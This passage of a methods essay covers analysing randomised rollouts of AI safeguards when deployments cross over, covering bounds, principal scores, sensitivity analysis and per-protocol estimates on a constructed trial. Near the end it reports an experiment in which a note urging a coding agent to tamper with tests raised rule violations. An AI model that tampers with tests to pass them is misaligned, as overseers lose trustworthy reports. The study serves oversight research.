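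The remedy is to resample whole organisations, with all their installations, instead of single installations. If the developer randomises every installation separately and only wants to draw conclusions about the deployments in the trial, the correlation matters less. If it wants to generalise to future customers, it should still resample organisations, because those in the trial are then a sample from a larger group. Either way, the bootstrap becomes unreliable if there are only a few dozen organisations or if one customer accounts for much of the data.

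### Missing outcomes when the odds differ

Unequal chances of assignment also affect the trimming bounds that Lee developed for missing wages. A safeguard trial would need these bounds if some deployments closed their accounts or stopped sending logs, so that the developer had no record of their incidents. Missing records are a separate problem from crossover, and a trial could easily have both.

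Lee's method uses the difference in reporting rates between the arms to estimate the share of deployments that report only because of their assignment. In the constructed trial this would be a mistake, because high-risk deployments are 31% of the assigned arm and 5% of the control arm. If high-risk deployments were less likely to share logs, the assigned arm would have a lower reporting rate even if the safeguard had no effect on reporting. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom, 2026) shows that the standard bounds are in general invalid when the chance of assignment differs between strata.

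One solution is to trim each stratum separately and average the results. This gives the sharpest bounds, but it can break down in small strata, where the trimming may depend on one or two observations. Ferman and colleagues therefore propose Lee-IPW bounds, named after inverse probability weighting, which use a single trimming share for the entire trial:

1. Weight the controls so that they have the same mix of strata as the assigned arm.
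2. Compare the reporting rates. The surplus in the assigned arm is the share to trim, assuming that assignment never makes a deployment stop reporting.
3. Reweight the outcomes in both arms so that they represent all the deployments that would report under either assignment.
4. Trim the assigned arm's reweighted outcomes from the top and then from the bottom, and subtract the weighted control average each time.

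These bounds are valid but not sharp, because they ignore differences in reporting between strata that could narrow them. A developer with two large risk classes would probably get narrower bounds by trimming each class separately. The Lee-IPW version is more useful if the developer has randomised within many small groups, such as the installations of each customer.

Ferman and colleagues also found that analysts can overstate the sampling error of bounds by ignoring how the trial assigned its units. They simulated trials with 10,000 units in closely matched pairs, with one unit in each pair receiving the treatment. The usual formula, which treats every assignment as independent, gave the lower bound an average standard error of 0.0569, but the bound varied between trials by only 0.0397. Intervals meant to have 95% coverage had about 99.5% coverage.

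The pairs in this simulation were matched on a variable that strongly predicted the outcome, so the loss would be smaller in a trial that only balanced assignment within two broad risk classes. But a developer that pairs similar organisations before randomising should record the pairs and use them to calculate the error, or it will lose much of the precision the pairing was meant to provide.

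## Point estimates in place of bounds, and the assumptions they need

In the constructed trial, the bounds put the new safeguard's effect on own-filter compliers between −3.5 and +12.0 points. Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2018) warn in *Principal Score Methods* that bounds can often be too wide for practical use. To get a single number, the analyst has to assume more about how the strata differ.

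### Principal ignorability

The most common choice is principal ignorability, the assumption that, among deployments with the same recorded characteristics, knowing a deployment's stratum would not help predict its outcome.

Feller and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the assumption. The strong version covers every type in each arm. In a safeguard trial, it would mean that similar compliers and never-takers in the assigned arm have the same incident rate, although only the compliers run the safeguard. This is hard to believe if the safeguard works. The weak version covers only types that are mixed together in the data, such as the compliers and always-takers that run the safeguard in the assigned arm.

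The constructed trial needs even less. The exclusion restriction already gives the rates for always-takers and never-takers, and Feller and colleagues show how to combine it with ignorability. The analyst then only has to assume that similar own-filter and unprotected compliers have the same incident rate when both run the new safeguard. If the developer recorded no characteristics at all, both groups get the joint rate of 4.43%:

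- unprotected compliers: 4.43 − 11.9 = −7.5 points
- own-filter compliers: 4.43 − 3.5 = +0.9 points

This is one point on the line of possible pairs, and the data fit its neighbours just as well.

### Weighting by the principal score

The assumption is easier to believe when the analyst compares only similar deployments. With many characteristics, though, hardly any two deployments match on all of them. Analysts therefore reduce the characteristics to a principal score, the predicted chance that a deployment belongs to a given stratum. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, set out the theory for turning these scores into weights. With the two slices used earlier (deployments with and without a filter before the trial), the calculation runs as follows:

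1. Predict the stratum. Within each slice, subtracting one arm's shares from the other's, as before, gives the chance of being each kind of complier. In slice 1, 19 of every 21 compliers are own-filter compliers; in slice 2, 1 of every 49. With many characteristics, a logistic regression replaces the slices.
2. Check the prediction. Assignment cannot change anything recorded beforehand, so within a stratum the weighted average of each characteristic should be the same in both arms. If it isn't, the model needs more detail.
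3. Divide the incidents. Once the always-takers' incidents are subtracted, slice 1 has 70 and slice 2 has 240. The own-filter compliers' portion is 70 × 19/21 + 240 × 1/49 = 68.2.
4. Calculate the rates: 68.2 / 2,000 = 3.4% for own-filter compliers and 241.8 / 5,000 = 4.8% for unprotected ones.
5. Subtract the rates without the safeguard, which gives effects of −0.1 and −7.1 points.

The first two steps use no outcome data. Ding and Lu value this because the analyst cannot keep adjusting the model until it produces the desired result.

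Accounting for one recorded characteristic changed the estimate from a harm of 0.9 points to a benefit of 0.1 points. Accounting for a second could change it again, in either direction.

Putting each deployment in its more likely group, instead of weighting by the fractions, can produce unreliable confidence intervals. Feller and colleagues simulated a method of this kind, which splits the sample by whether the score is above average. Even when ignorability held, its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 68% of the time in one case, compared with close to 95% for weighting.

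Weighting also fails if ignorability is false. In another of their simulations, the true effect was 0.5, and two types of student differed by 0.5 in their untreated outcomes for reasons the covariate did not capture. The weighted estimate was off by 0.25, and its 95% interval contained the true effect in 1% of runs. The check in step 2 would not detect this bias because it covers only recorded characteristics. When Feller and colleagues applied the method to Head Start, they achieved good balance on 20 characteristics, including an earlier test score, but still called the ignorability assumptions "quite heroic".

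### Using differences between sites

A trial that randomises separately at many sites can also provide a point estimate. Suppose the constructed trial covers two regions. Region A has 3,000 compliers, none with a filter of their own, and the average effect among them is −6.5 points. Region B has 4,000 compliers, half with their own filter, and the average effect is −4.0 points. If the safeguard has the same average effect on unprotected compliers in both regions, its average effect on own-filter compliers must be −1.5 points, because −4.0 is halfway between −6.5 and −1.5.

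With more sites, the analyst fits a line through the site averages. Yuan and colleagues do this for the school lotteries with the equation

complier effect at site k = low-quality effect + φ × (high-quality effect − low-quality effect) + error

where φ is the share of the site's compliers who would otherwise attend a high-quality school. The line's intercept estimates the effect on low-quality compliers and its slope estimates the difference between the two groups. The effects can vary from site to site, but the variation must be uncorrelated with φ. Yuan and colleagues call this zero-correlation assumption very strong. Well-prepared students, for example, may be more likely to have a good school available and may also respond differently to an early college.

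This problem could arise in the safeguard trial. If customers in region B run their own filters because attackers target the region, the safeguard may also prevent more incidents there. If its effect on unprotected compliers in B is −9.0, then its effect on own-filter compliers is +1.0, and the analyst's estimate of −1.5 has the wrong sign.

For 38 of the lotteries, Yuan and colleagues estimated effects between 5.7 and 8.5 points for both groups, with no meaningful difference between them. They consider this consistent with the bounds of Miratrix and colleagues, given how noisy the estimate for high-quality compliers is. But their point estimates for high-quality compliers exceed the upper bound on that group's gain, which was 2.5 points, or 5.1 with sampling error. A straight line is not constrained by that bound. The sample also had little information about this group, because 22 of the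 38 lotteries had no estimated high-quality compliers. Errors in estimating φ also flatten the line, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for a linear pattern in the errors around their line and found none. This is weak support for the assumption, because ordinary regression produces errors that have no linear relationship with φ, so the plot would look roughly flat even if the assumption were false.

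### Mixture models

An analyst can avoid both assumptions by specifying the shape of the outcome distribution in each stratum, as the Head Start study did with its bell curves. Such mixture models can give very imprecise estimates. Ding and Lu compare one with principal-score weighting on a trial of two drug combinations for prostate cancer, estimating the effect on quality of life among patients who would survive a year on either combination. The mixture model gave an estimate of 12.34 with a standard error of 47.17, while weighting gave 3.07 with a standard error of 2.98.

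One problem is that a very narrow bell curve centred on a single patient can make the model appear to fit arbitrarily well. These estimates can be unstable even when the assumed shapes are correct, as Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) note in *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability*.

### Protection against a wrong model

Weighting depends on a correct model of the principal score. Jiang and colleagues reduce this dependence by combining that model with two others, one for the chance of assignment and one for the average outcome given a unit's assignment, its characteristics and the condition it runs. Their estimator is triply robust, which means it approaches the right answer in large samples if any two of the three models are correct. In a randomised trial the developer knows the chance of assignment, so only one of the other two models has to be correct.

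This protects against modelling the recorded characteristics wrongly, for instance by leaving a curved term out of a regression, but it doesn't help if those characteristics are inadequate, because the estimator still assumes ignorability.

### Between a single number and the worst case

The single number and the worst-case range are two ends of a scale. Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, work out the ranges in between. They start from an unrecorded trait that differs between two strata, such as being a target for attackers, and describe it with two ratios:

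- R₁ is how many times more common the trait can be in one stratum than in the other.
- R₂ is the highest average outcome across values of the trait divided by the lowest.

Together these give the bounding factor,

B = R₁ × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1)

and the average outcomes of the two strata can differ by at most a factor of B. A trait that is twice as common in one stratum and triples the incident rate gives B = 6 / 4 = 1.5. B can never exceed the smaller of the two ratios, so a trait that barely affects incidents does little damage however unevenly it is spread.

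If a stratum makes up a share w of a mixture with average rate m, its own rate lies between

m / (w + (1 − w) × B) and m / (w + (1 − w) / B)

Chen and colleagues apply the same limit to the chance of having no incident, but that makes no difference when incidents are rare. They derive the formula for trials with two conditions, but it also works for the two kinds of complier here once the always-takers are subtracted, with m = 4.43% and w = 2/7 for own-filter compliers.

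| Bounding factor (constructed data, no slices) | Effect on unprotected compliers, in points | Effect on own-filter compliers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignorability) | −7.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.5 | −8.0 to −7.0 | −0.2 to +2.3 |
| 2 | −8.5 to −6.7 | −0.9 to +3.4 |
| 5 | −9.8 to −6.2 | −2.4 to +6.8 |
| No limit (worst case) | −11.9 to −5.7 | −3.5 to +12.0 |

The calculation also runs backwards, to find how strong a trait would have to be to erase an effect. The estimated harm to own-filter compliers disappears if their rate is 3.5% and the unprotected compliers' rate is 4.8%, which is a factor of 1.37. To produce that factor, both ratios must be at least 1.37 and the larger one at least

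1.37 + √(1.37 × 0.37) = 2.1

Chen and colleagues call this last figure the principal E-value. A trait that was 2.1 times as common among unprotected compliers and multiplied the incident rate by 2.1 could explain all of the estimated harm. No trait could erase the benefit to unprotected compliers, because they are 5.7 points better off even in the worst case.

A second parameter, θ, allows for defiers. Chen and colleagues prove that the E-value for compliers is lowest when there are no defiers, so if a given hidden trait would not overturn a finding about compliers under monotonicity, it would not overturn it with defiers either.

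Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with two studies. The first, a World Health Organization survey of 5,882 people, concerns damp housing and depression. Among people whom damp housing would make physically ill, it multiplied the risk of depression by an estimated 2.60 for those with less education and 1.55 for the rest. To judge how strong a hidden trait might be, they calculated the two ratios for recorded traits such as smoking, employment and crowding. None was strong enough to erase either effect.

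The second study is of Job Corps, the training programme whose effect on wages Lee bounded. The estimate is the chance that a randomly chosen complier assigned to the programme earns more than one who was not, with ties counted as half. It was 0.46 for men and 0.51 for women, where 0.5 means no effect. As expected with estimates this close to 0.5, a hidden trait as strong as age or education could erase the men's result, and one as strong as any recorded trait could erase the women's.

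### What a developer's records leave out

At least two unrecorded traits could influence both what a deployment runs and how many incidents it has. One is the operator's caution. A cautious operator is more likely to install its own filter and probably also vets its users. Own-filter compliers would then have fewer incidents than unprotected compliers when both run the new safeguard, and assuming ignorability would make the safeguard look worse for the own-filter compliers than it is.

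The other trait is exposure to attack. An operator under frequent attack has more reason to install a filter, and will have more incidents whichever filter it runs. Exposure therefore biases the estimate in the opposite direction to caution. If caution halves the own-filter compliers' rate relative to the unprotected compliers', the safeguard's effect on them is −0.9, and if exposure doubles it, the effect is +3.4. A developer that knows both traits matter still can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

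Ding and Lu describe a medical case much like this. In 1980 a clinic in Indiana sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to give their patients flu shots. Frail patients may be more likely to be hospitalised and to get the shot whether or not their doctor got a letter. Under ignorability, the letters reduced flu-related hospital visits among compliers by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.2-point reduction to a 1.6-point increase. Ding and Lu then let the strata's risks differ by a factor of up to two. When they assumed that always-takers were the frailest patients and never-takers the healthiest, most intervals excluded zero.

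Part of the assumption is testable. Ding and Lu point out that ignorability and the exclusion restriction can contradict each other, and in the constructed trial they do. Under the exclusion restriction, always-takers have the same rates in both arms, 5% for ordinary deployments and 11.7% for high-risk ones. If ignorability held given risk class, every other deployment running the safeguard would have these rates too. High-risk always-takers alone make up 7.5% of the safeguard's users in the assigned arm, so the overall rate there would be at least 5.5%, but it is 5%. Either the exclusion restriction is wrong or always-takers differ from compliers in some way that risk class doesn't capture.

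The same test cannot compare the two kinds of complier, because we cannot observe either kind separately running the safeguard in either arm. If ignorability fails for always-takers, analysts should be wary of assuming it for compliers.

Defenders answer that better records would help. Ding and Lu urge researchers to collect, at the design stage, characteristics that predict both the stratum and the outcome, and to add a sensitivity analysis to every such analysis. A developer is well placed to collect these characteristics, since its logs from before the trial may show blocked requests, suspected attacks and whether a filter was running.

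In the constructed trial, if the two kinds of complier may still differ by a factor of up to 2 within each of the two slices, the effect on own-filter compliers lies between −0.5 and +0.3 points. Without slices, the range is −0.9 to +3.4. Most compliers in each slice are of one kind, so the result depends little on ignorability.

The factor of 2 is a judgement, but recorded traits can inform it. Among always-takers, high-risk deployments have 2.3 times the incident rate of ordinary ones. To produce a factor of 2, a hidden trait with that much influence would have to be eight times as common in one kind of complier as in the other. A sustained attack on particular customers could affect incident rates more than risk class, and a developer that expects one should allow for a larger factor.

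## The case for estimating the effect on everyone instead

The bounds and point estimates so far apply only to compliers. A developer about to make the safeguard compulsory has to decide for all 10,000 deployments in the constructed trial, and 3,000 of them are always-takers or never-takers. Critics of principal stratification think this developer should estimate the effect on everyone, or average treatment effect (ATE). This is the incident rate if every deployment ran the new safeguard, minus the rate if none did.

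Didelez, Meng and Sheehan (2010), in *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology*, report that epidemiologists mostly want to compare exposing a whole population with exposing nobody. Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, wrote that the complier effect is "not generally relevant to epidemiological questions". Robins and Greenland had made a similar argument in 1996, in a comment on the paper by Angrist, Imbens and Rubin. Imbens (2014), in *Rejoinder*, quotes Swanson and Hernán's statement and disputes it.

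Researchers who settle for the complier effect often describe it as a different effect. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, reviewed 309 studies from leading journals in economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Many estimated the effect on compliers, though few had set out to study compliers, and 61% of the studies that estimated this effect made claims suggesting they had estimated something else. A developer would make the same mistake by reading −5.07 points as the benefit of a compulsory filter to the average customer. If the filter did nothing for always-takers and never-takers, the effect on everyone would be only −3.55 points.

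### A goal or a tool?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal inference, separates four uses of principal strata in *Principal Stratification* (2011). He accepts using strata to sort units by how they respond, to work towards bounds or approximations for the whole population, or to study a stratum that is itself of interest. He objects to the fourth use, which treats strata as a framework that admits only questions about strata, because "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions". Of all the papers on principal strata he had read, he could name only one that explained why anyone would care about the stratum.

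His main example is the direct effect of a treatment, the part that does not pass through an intermediate variable. In a safeguard trial, the developer might ask how much of the effect of assignment comes from the announcement email and how much from the filter. An analyst restricted to strata can isolate the email's effect only among always-takers and never-takers, because assignment does not change whether they use the filter. This excludes the compliers, which make up 70% of deployments and are the only ones that both the email and the filter could affect.

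Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal stratification – a goal or a tool?"*, answered Pearl's challenge with the example of vaccine trials. A vaccine might lower the amount of HIV in the blood of people who catch the virus anyway, and some of the paper's strata contain the people who would be infected whether or not they were vaccinated. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Devan Mehrotra defended an analysis of this kind, which his team had planned as the primary analysis in an HIV vaccine trial. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who these people are, or who they would be in the next population, and that behaviour often changes once a trial's results come out. He found compliers less problematic, at least in trials where controls cannot get the treatment.

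The vaccine argument is hard to apply to safeguards. It concerns viral load after infection, which, like wages in the Job Corps study, exists only for some people. Every deployment either has a serious incident or does not, whatever safeguards it runs, so the effect on everyone is well defined. A defence of the complier effect therefore has to be based on the decision that effect informs.

### Does a deployment have a type?

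Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, go further than Pearl and doubt that most strata exist. Their title comes from a joke about a mathematician on a desert island who solves the problem of opening tinned tuna by imagining a can opener. The analyst similarly imagines that each person has a fixed type before treatment begins.

They argue that a person belongs to a stratum only if there is a definite answer to what that person would do under each assignment. There is such an answer if facts measurable beforehand fully determine the choice, as they might for a perfectly rational agent with known preferences. But psychologists find that people often react differently from how they said they would. If choices are partly random, they conclude, it makes no sense to ask which stratum someone belongs to or to estimate an effect for it.

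In some deployments, the response to assignment is deterministic, as when an organisation has a policy of accepting every default. It probably isn't for a user who disables the filter because it blocked something on a busy afternoon.

The complier ratio can still be useful when chance helps determine whether a deployment runs the safeguard. If assignment never lowers a deployment's probability of running it, and the chance factors involved are unrelated to the deployment's incidents, the ratio is an average effect weighted by how much assignment raises each deployment's probability. A deployment whose probability rises from 10% to 90% counts twice as much as one whose probability rises from 30% to 70%. The second condition may fail because a burst of dangerous requests could both cause an incident and annoy the user into switching the filter off.

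Dawid and Didelez also concede that compliers, if they exist, could be of direct interest in drug trials, because doctors can encourage patients to take a drug but cannot force them. Like the reply to Deaton, this argument applies to a developer that turns the safeguard on by default but not to one that removes the off switch.

The critics also object that no experiment could prove a claim about a stratum wrong. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes this point about strata defined by survival, which rest on assumptions about two situations that nobody can observe together. The developer could, in principle, test a claim about the effect on everyone by enforcing the safeguard in one random group of deployments, blocking it in another, and checking whether the difference falls within the predicted range.

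### Worst-case bounds for everyone

Without such an experiment, the constructed trial lacks two figures: the never-takers' incident rate with the new safeguard and the always-takers' rate without it. Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990 proposed filling gaps like these with the most extreme possible values:

- If every deployment ran the safeguard, the 80% that ran it in the assigned arm would contribute 80% × 5% = 4.0 points to the overall incident rate. The other 20% could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the rate would be between 4.0% and 24.0%.
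- If no deployment ran it, the 90% of controls that did without it would contribute 8.15 points. The other 10% could contribute 0 to 10, so the rate would be between 8.15% and 18.15%.

The effect on everyone is therefore between 4.0 − 18.15 = −14.15 points and 24.0 − 8.15 = +15.85 points. This calculation assumes the exclusion restriction but not monotonicity, and it does not use types.

Alexander Balke and Pearl showed in 1997 how to find the narrowest possible bounds on the average effect for yes-or-no data. They sorted units into 16 types, combining the four ways a unit's treatment can respond to assignment with the four ways its outcome can respond to treatment. The bounds are the smallest and largest average effects among the mixtures of types that fit the data. This is what Pearl means by using strata as a tool. These bounds are sometimes narrower than Robins's and Manski's, but they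 are the same for the constructed trial.

The range is 30 points wide because assignment leaves the behaviour of 30% of deployments unchanged, and each of their missing outcomes could be an incident or not. More data would not narrow it. Rarer incidents narrowed the ranges for the two kinds of complier, but they would not narrow this one, because the trial provides no total that would limit the missing outcomes.

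The bounds on the effect for everyone are often very wide. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (Locher, Richardson and Stensrud, 2026) reanalyses a trial of extra MRI scans for 40,373 women with very dense breast tissue. No one in the control group had a scan, and 41% of the invited women went without one. Among compliers, the scans lowered the rate of breast cancer by 0.42 percentage points. For all the women, the effect could be anywhere from −0.45 to +40.2 percentage points. The upper bound assumes that every woman who skipped the scan would have developed cancer if she had been scanned.

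Imbens gives another reason not to rely on these bounds alone. He imagines two studies, each with equal numbers of compliers and never-takers, in which the bounds for everyone are −19 to +31 points. The treatment lowers the outcome by 25 points among compliers in one study and raises it by 25 points in the other. The bounds don't show this difference because they don't use the never-takers' observed outcomes, which are needed to estimate the complier effect. He recommends reporting both the bounds and the complier effect, which seems right for a safeguard trial too, since it requires nothing extra.

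### Assumptions that narrow the range

An analyst who assumes that the average effect is the same for compliers and non-compliers can give a single estimate for everyone, which would be −5.07 points in the constructed trial. Hernán and Robins (2006), in *Instruments for Causal Inference*, call the conditions for estimating the average effect strong, and Imbens sees a growing consensus that assuming equal effects is unrealistic. The assumption is especially hard to defend here, since never-takers may have rejected the safeguard because it suits them badly.

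A weaker assumption, which Manski introduced in 1997 as monotone treatment response, fixes only the direction of the effect. Here it means that the safeguard never causes an incident in a deployment that would otherwise have avoided one. Under this assumption, if the 20% of the assigned arm that did not run the safeguard had run it, that arm's incident rate would have been at most 5.50%. If the 10% of controls that ran it had not, the control arm's rate would have been at least 9.05%. The effect on everyone is therefore between −14.15 and −3.55 points, and the ITT effect of −3.55 points is the most cautious estimate of the benefit.

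Locher and colleagues also consider limits on the size of the effect and on how much the types differ. The table applies versions of these limits to the constructed trial. Its last column compares a compulsory safeguard with leaving customers to find it for themselves, as in the control arm.

| Assumption (constructed data) | Everyone compared with no one, in points | Everyone compared with the control arm, in points |
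|---|---|---|
| None about the missing rates | −14.15 to +15.85 | −5.05 to +14.95 |
| The safeguard raises neither group's rate by more than a fifth | −14.15 to −3.10 | −5.05 to −3.25 |
| The safeguard never causes an incident | −14.15 to −3.55 | −5.05 to −3.55 |
| Types differ no more in their missing rates than in their observed ones | −5.07 to −3.36 | −4.56 to −3.76 |

The last row assumes that the gap between the never-takers' and compliers' incident rates is no larger with the safeguard than without it. Without the safeguard, the rates are 7.5% and 9.5%, so the gap with it is at most 2 points. The same reasoning limits the always-takers' rate without the safeguard. Locher and colleagues applied this restriction to an experiment that offered some people Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It narrowed the range for the effect on health care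 use from between −28.8 and +41.6 points to between +13.9 and +22.0 points.

The comparison with the control arm is closer to the developer's decision, because the developer's real alternative is to leave the safeguard optional. It also gives narrower ranges, because always-takers run the safeguard either way, so the comparison doesn't need their unobserved incident rate without it. If the filter never causes incidents, making it compulsory would avert between 3.55 and 5.05 incidents per 100 deployments, which is precise enough for most purposes.

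If a developer already turns the filter on by default, removing the off switch would change only the never-takers' condition. They contribute 1.5 points to the assigned arm's incident rate, so a compulsory filter would avert at most 1.5 more incidents per 100 deployments. If the change would drive away many customers, that limit may be enough reason to reject it.

Locher and colleagues also turn the question around and ask how bad the missing outcomes would have to be to reverse the decision. In the MRI trial, a scan would have to multiply the cancer rate of the women who skipped it by 2.26. In the constructed trial, a compulsory safeguard does worse than an optional one only if the never-takers' rate with it exceeds

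(9.05 − 4.0) / 20 = 25.25%

which is more than three times their current rate.

The assumption that the filter never causes incidents is stronger than it looks, although most people would consider it unlikely that a filter would cause them. A quarter of the never-takers run their own filter, and the new one might be worse. Others might move risky work to an account elsewhere if the filter were compulsory. These figures also don't include any effect a full rollout might have on incidents through other deployments.

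### The effect of keeping the safeguard on

Hernán and colleagues favour the per-protocol effect, which in a trial lasting months compares what would happen if every deployment ran the safeguard throughout with what would happen if none ever ran it. To define this effect, the protocol has to specify whether an hour's outage counts as switching off and whether controls may install their own filters. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* notes a similar difficulty in defining what it means to complete a treatment delivered over the internet.

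The usual method censors a deployment when it departs from its assigned condition, which means ignoring its outcomes from then on. Similar deployments that stayed then receive extra weight to stand in for it. Take 1,000 assigned deployments in one month, again with constructed figures:

1. The filter blocks many requests in 200 deployments, and half of these switch it off. It blocks few in the other 800, and 5% of these switch it off.
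2. The 100 heavily blocked deployments that remain each get a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The 760 others get a weight of 1 / 0.95 = 1.05.
3. In the following month, 2% of the heavily blocked deployments have an incident, as do 0.5% of the others. The weighted rate is (100 × 2 × 2% + 760 × 1.05 × 0.5%) / 1,000 = 0.8%.

Without weights, the rate would be 0.67%, because the riskiest deployments were the most likely to leave. In later months, the analyst divides each deployment's weight by its chance of staying another month. The analyst uses the same procedure for controls that obtain the safeguard.

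The method assumes that, among deployments with the same recorded history, those that switch would have had the same incident rate as those that stay if they had stayed too. This resembles principal ignorability, and unrecorded differences in caution or exposure to attack could violate either assumption. This one is somewhat easier to defend because the analyst can use what happened during the trial, up to the moment of switching. But if some kinds of customers always refuse the filter, weighting cannot correct for this because there are no similar deployments left to represent them.

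To use the method, a developer would need to record:

- the time of every switch, and what the deployment ran afterwards
- requests blocked, false alarms, suspected attacks and incidents up to that point
- changes in who administers the deployment and what they use it for
- the same customer's activity on other accounts

The second item has to come from both arms. In the control arm, the developer could run the filter without blocking anything and log what it would have blocked.

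### Lessons from cancer trials

Cancer researchers have long faced this problem, because patients in the control arm often receive the new drug once their disease gets worse. This dilutes the difference in survival between the arms, as leakage dilutes the difference in outcomes in a safeguard trial. One common remedy is to censor patients when they switch and weight the rest, as above.

Another is the rank-preserving structural failure time model, which Robins and Anastasios Tsiatis published in 1991. It assumes that the drug stretches survival time by the same factor for everyone. For a safeguard, the outcome would be the time until the first serious incident:

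1. Guess a factor, such as 2.
2. Work out how long each deployment would have lasted without the safeguard. A control that ran unprotected for 30 days, then obtained the safeguard and had an incident 40 days later, would have lasted 30 + 40/2 = 50 days.
3. Compare these adjusted times between the arms. If the guess is right, they should match apart from chance, because random assignment made the arms alike.
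4. Try other factors until the times match.

This method needs no record of why anyone switched, because it relies on randomisation alone. Its weakness is that it assumes a common factor, when a control that seeks out the filter while under attack may benefit more, or less, than one that had it from the start. Also, about 91% of controls in the constructed trial would finish without an incident, so for most deployments the analyst would know only that the time to an incident exceeds the length of the trial. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, agreement between them would be more reassuring than either result alone.

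### Randomising inside an agent's run

When the software itself controls whether a safeguard runs, much of this analysis is unnecessary. In November 2026, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues at Stanford published *Knowing When to Intervene*, which describes a method for testing interventions on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by calling software tools. The method randomises at each decision point within a run instead of once per run. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the harness (the program that runs the experiment) freezes the proposal and flips a fair coin to decide whether to execute the call or send it to a stronger model for review. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it, or have the agent ask the customer a question.

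One set of runs provides estimates of three effects:

- the effect of reviewing one decision while later reviews remain random
- the effect of reviewing one decision with no reviews afterwards
- the gain from reviewing every decision of a certain kind, such as every cancellation, compared with never reviewing

The last is not simply a sum of effects on single decisions, because a review can change which calls the agent makes later.

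For the first effect, Sawarni and colleagues use augmented inverse probability weighting. They predict each run's outcome with and without the review, then correct the predictions using the actual outcomes, weighted by the inverse of the chance of assignment. Because that chance is known to be one half, the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. The other two effects require g-estimation, which Robins developed for trials with non-compliance. Much as in the cancer model, they subtract the supposed effects of later reviews and look for values that leave the remainder unrelated to the coin flips. These estimates can be wrong if the model of how effects vary is wrong.

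The experiments used three established benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agent's task | Intervention | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail | Customer support for a shop | Review of tool calls | 2,280 per agent |
| ToolSandbox | Errands on a simulated phone | Review of tool calls | 3,096 per agent |
| ImpossibleBench | Coding, sometimes with contradictory tests | A note urging the agent to break the rules | 1,218 analysed |

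In the shop, Sawarni and colleagues estimated the gain from nine selective review policies for an agent running GPT-5 nano, and all nine estimates were positive. To check them, they ran each policy 456 times. The direct result fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of the nine. This is good evidence for g-estimation in this setting, though some of the intervals were wide.

Averages could hide useful targets for review. On the simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the one tool that builds timestamps, the estimate was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the intervals for the 49 overlapping groups of decisions aren't adjusted for multiple comparisons, so a few would probably exclude zero by chance. Sawarni and colleagues suggest confirming such findings in separate trials.

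The coding experiment tested an attack instead of a safeguard. After a failed submission, the harness randomly gave an agent running Qwen3.5 Flash either a neutral note or one encouraging it to tamper with the tests. The tampering note increased rule violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left. It added 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests already passed, but only 0.3 when fewer than half did. A developer could use such results to decide when to watch an agent most closely.

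The review experiments have no crossover because the harness enforces each assignment and the agent cannot refuse. The effect of assigning a review is therefore the effect of the review itself, averaged over every decision in the group, and estimating it requires no strata or bounds. In the coding experiment, the agent can ignore the note, so the estimates are effects of assigning the note, like an ITT effect.

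Enforcement inside the harness does not show what users would choose. A language model simulated the shop's customers, and no operator could turn off the reviewer for being slow or expensive. A developer that hosts its own system could enforce a filter on live accounts in the same way. But customers who dislike the filter could leave or take their riskiest requests elsewhere, and the developer would then have missing outcomes instead of crossover.

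## How much crossover trials of AI have, and what design can do about it

People can ignore their assignments in a trial, whereas an experimenter's software can enforce every assignment given to an AI agent. How much this matters depends on how many people ignore theirs. If 5% of deployments would run the same thing regardless of assignment, the complier effect is about 5% larger than the ITT effect, and few decisions would depend on which effect the developer used. In the constructed trial that share is 30%, and the complier effect is 43% larger.

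No developer appears to have published a randomised rollout of a safeguard that reports how many users in each arm ran it. OpenAI's account of its A/B tests lists the kinds of outcome it recorded but gives no figures on crossover. Most of the evidence on crossover comes from trials of AI access, in which researchers give some people an AI tool, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do a task.

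### What practitioners report

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running randomised trials of AI. Only one worked at an AI company. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and the interviewees expected three to stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons.

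Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination (also called leakage), in which controls use a forbidden AI tool themselves, from spillover, in which controls pick up strategies from people who have the tool. One interviewee said, "I expect cheating to be much more salient in LLM uplift studies" (trials of access to large language models) than in drug trials, where controls probably can't get the drug. The interviews don't provide a rate of contamination, but they suggest it will be worse in long trials in realistic settings than in short laboratory trials. Rewards for good performance make a trial more realistic but also give controls a reason to cheat.

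The interviewees also worried about intervention fidelity, meaning whether participants receive the treatment the researchers set out to test. A provider can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters during a trial without telling anyone. One interviewee had noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, and could no longer access the earlier version. If a change reaches everyone at once, the arms stay comparable, though the trial estimates the effect of a changing system. If it reaches some participants before others, the participants are no longer all receiving the same treatment.

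In a safeguard trial, an update to the underlying model can cause leakage without anyone choosing it. Suppose the developer trains the model in the third month to refuse many of the requests that the new filter blocks. Every control then has part of the safeguard's protection, but the logs still record them as having "nothing extra". The developer could freeze the model until the trial ends, but then everyone in the trial would have to wait for improvements.

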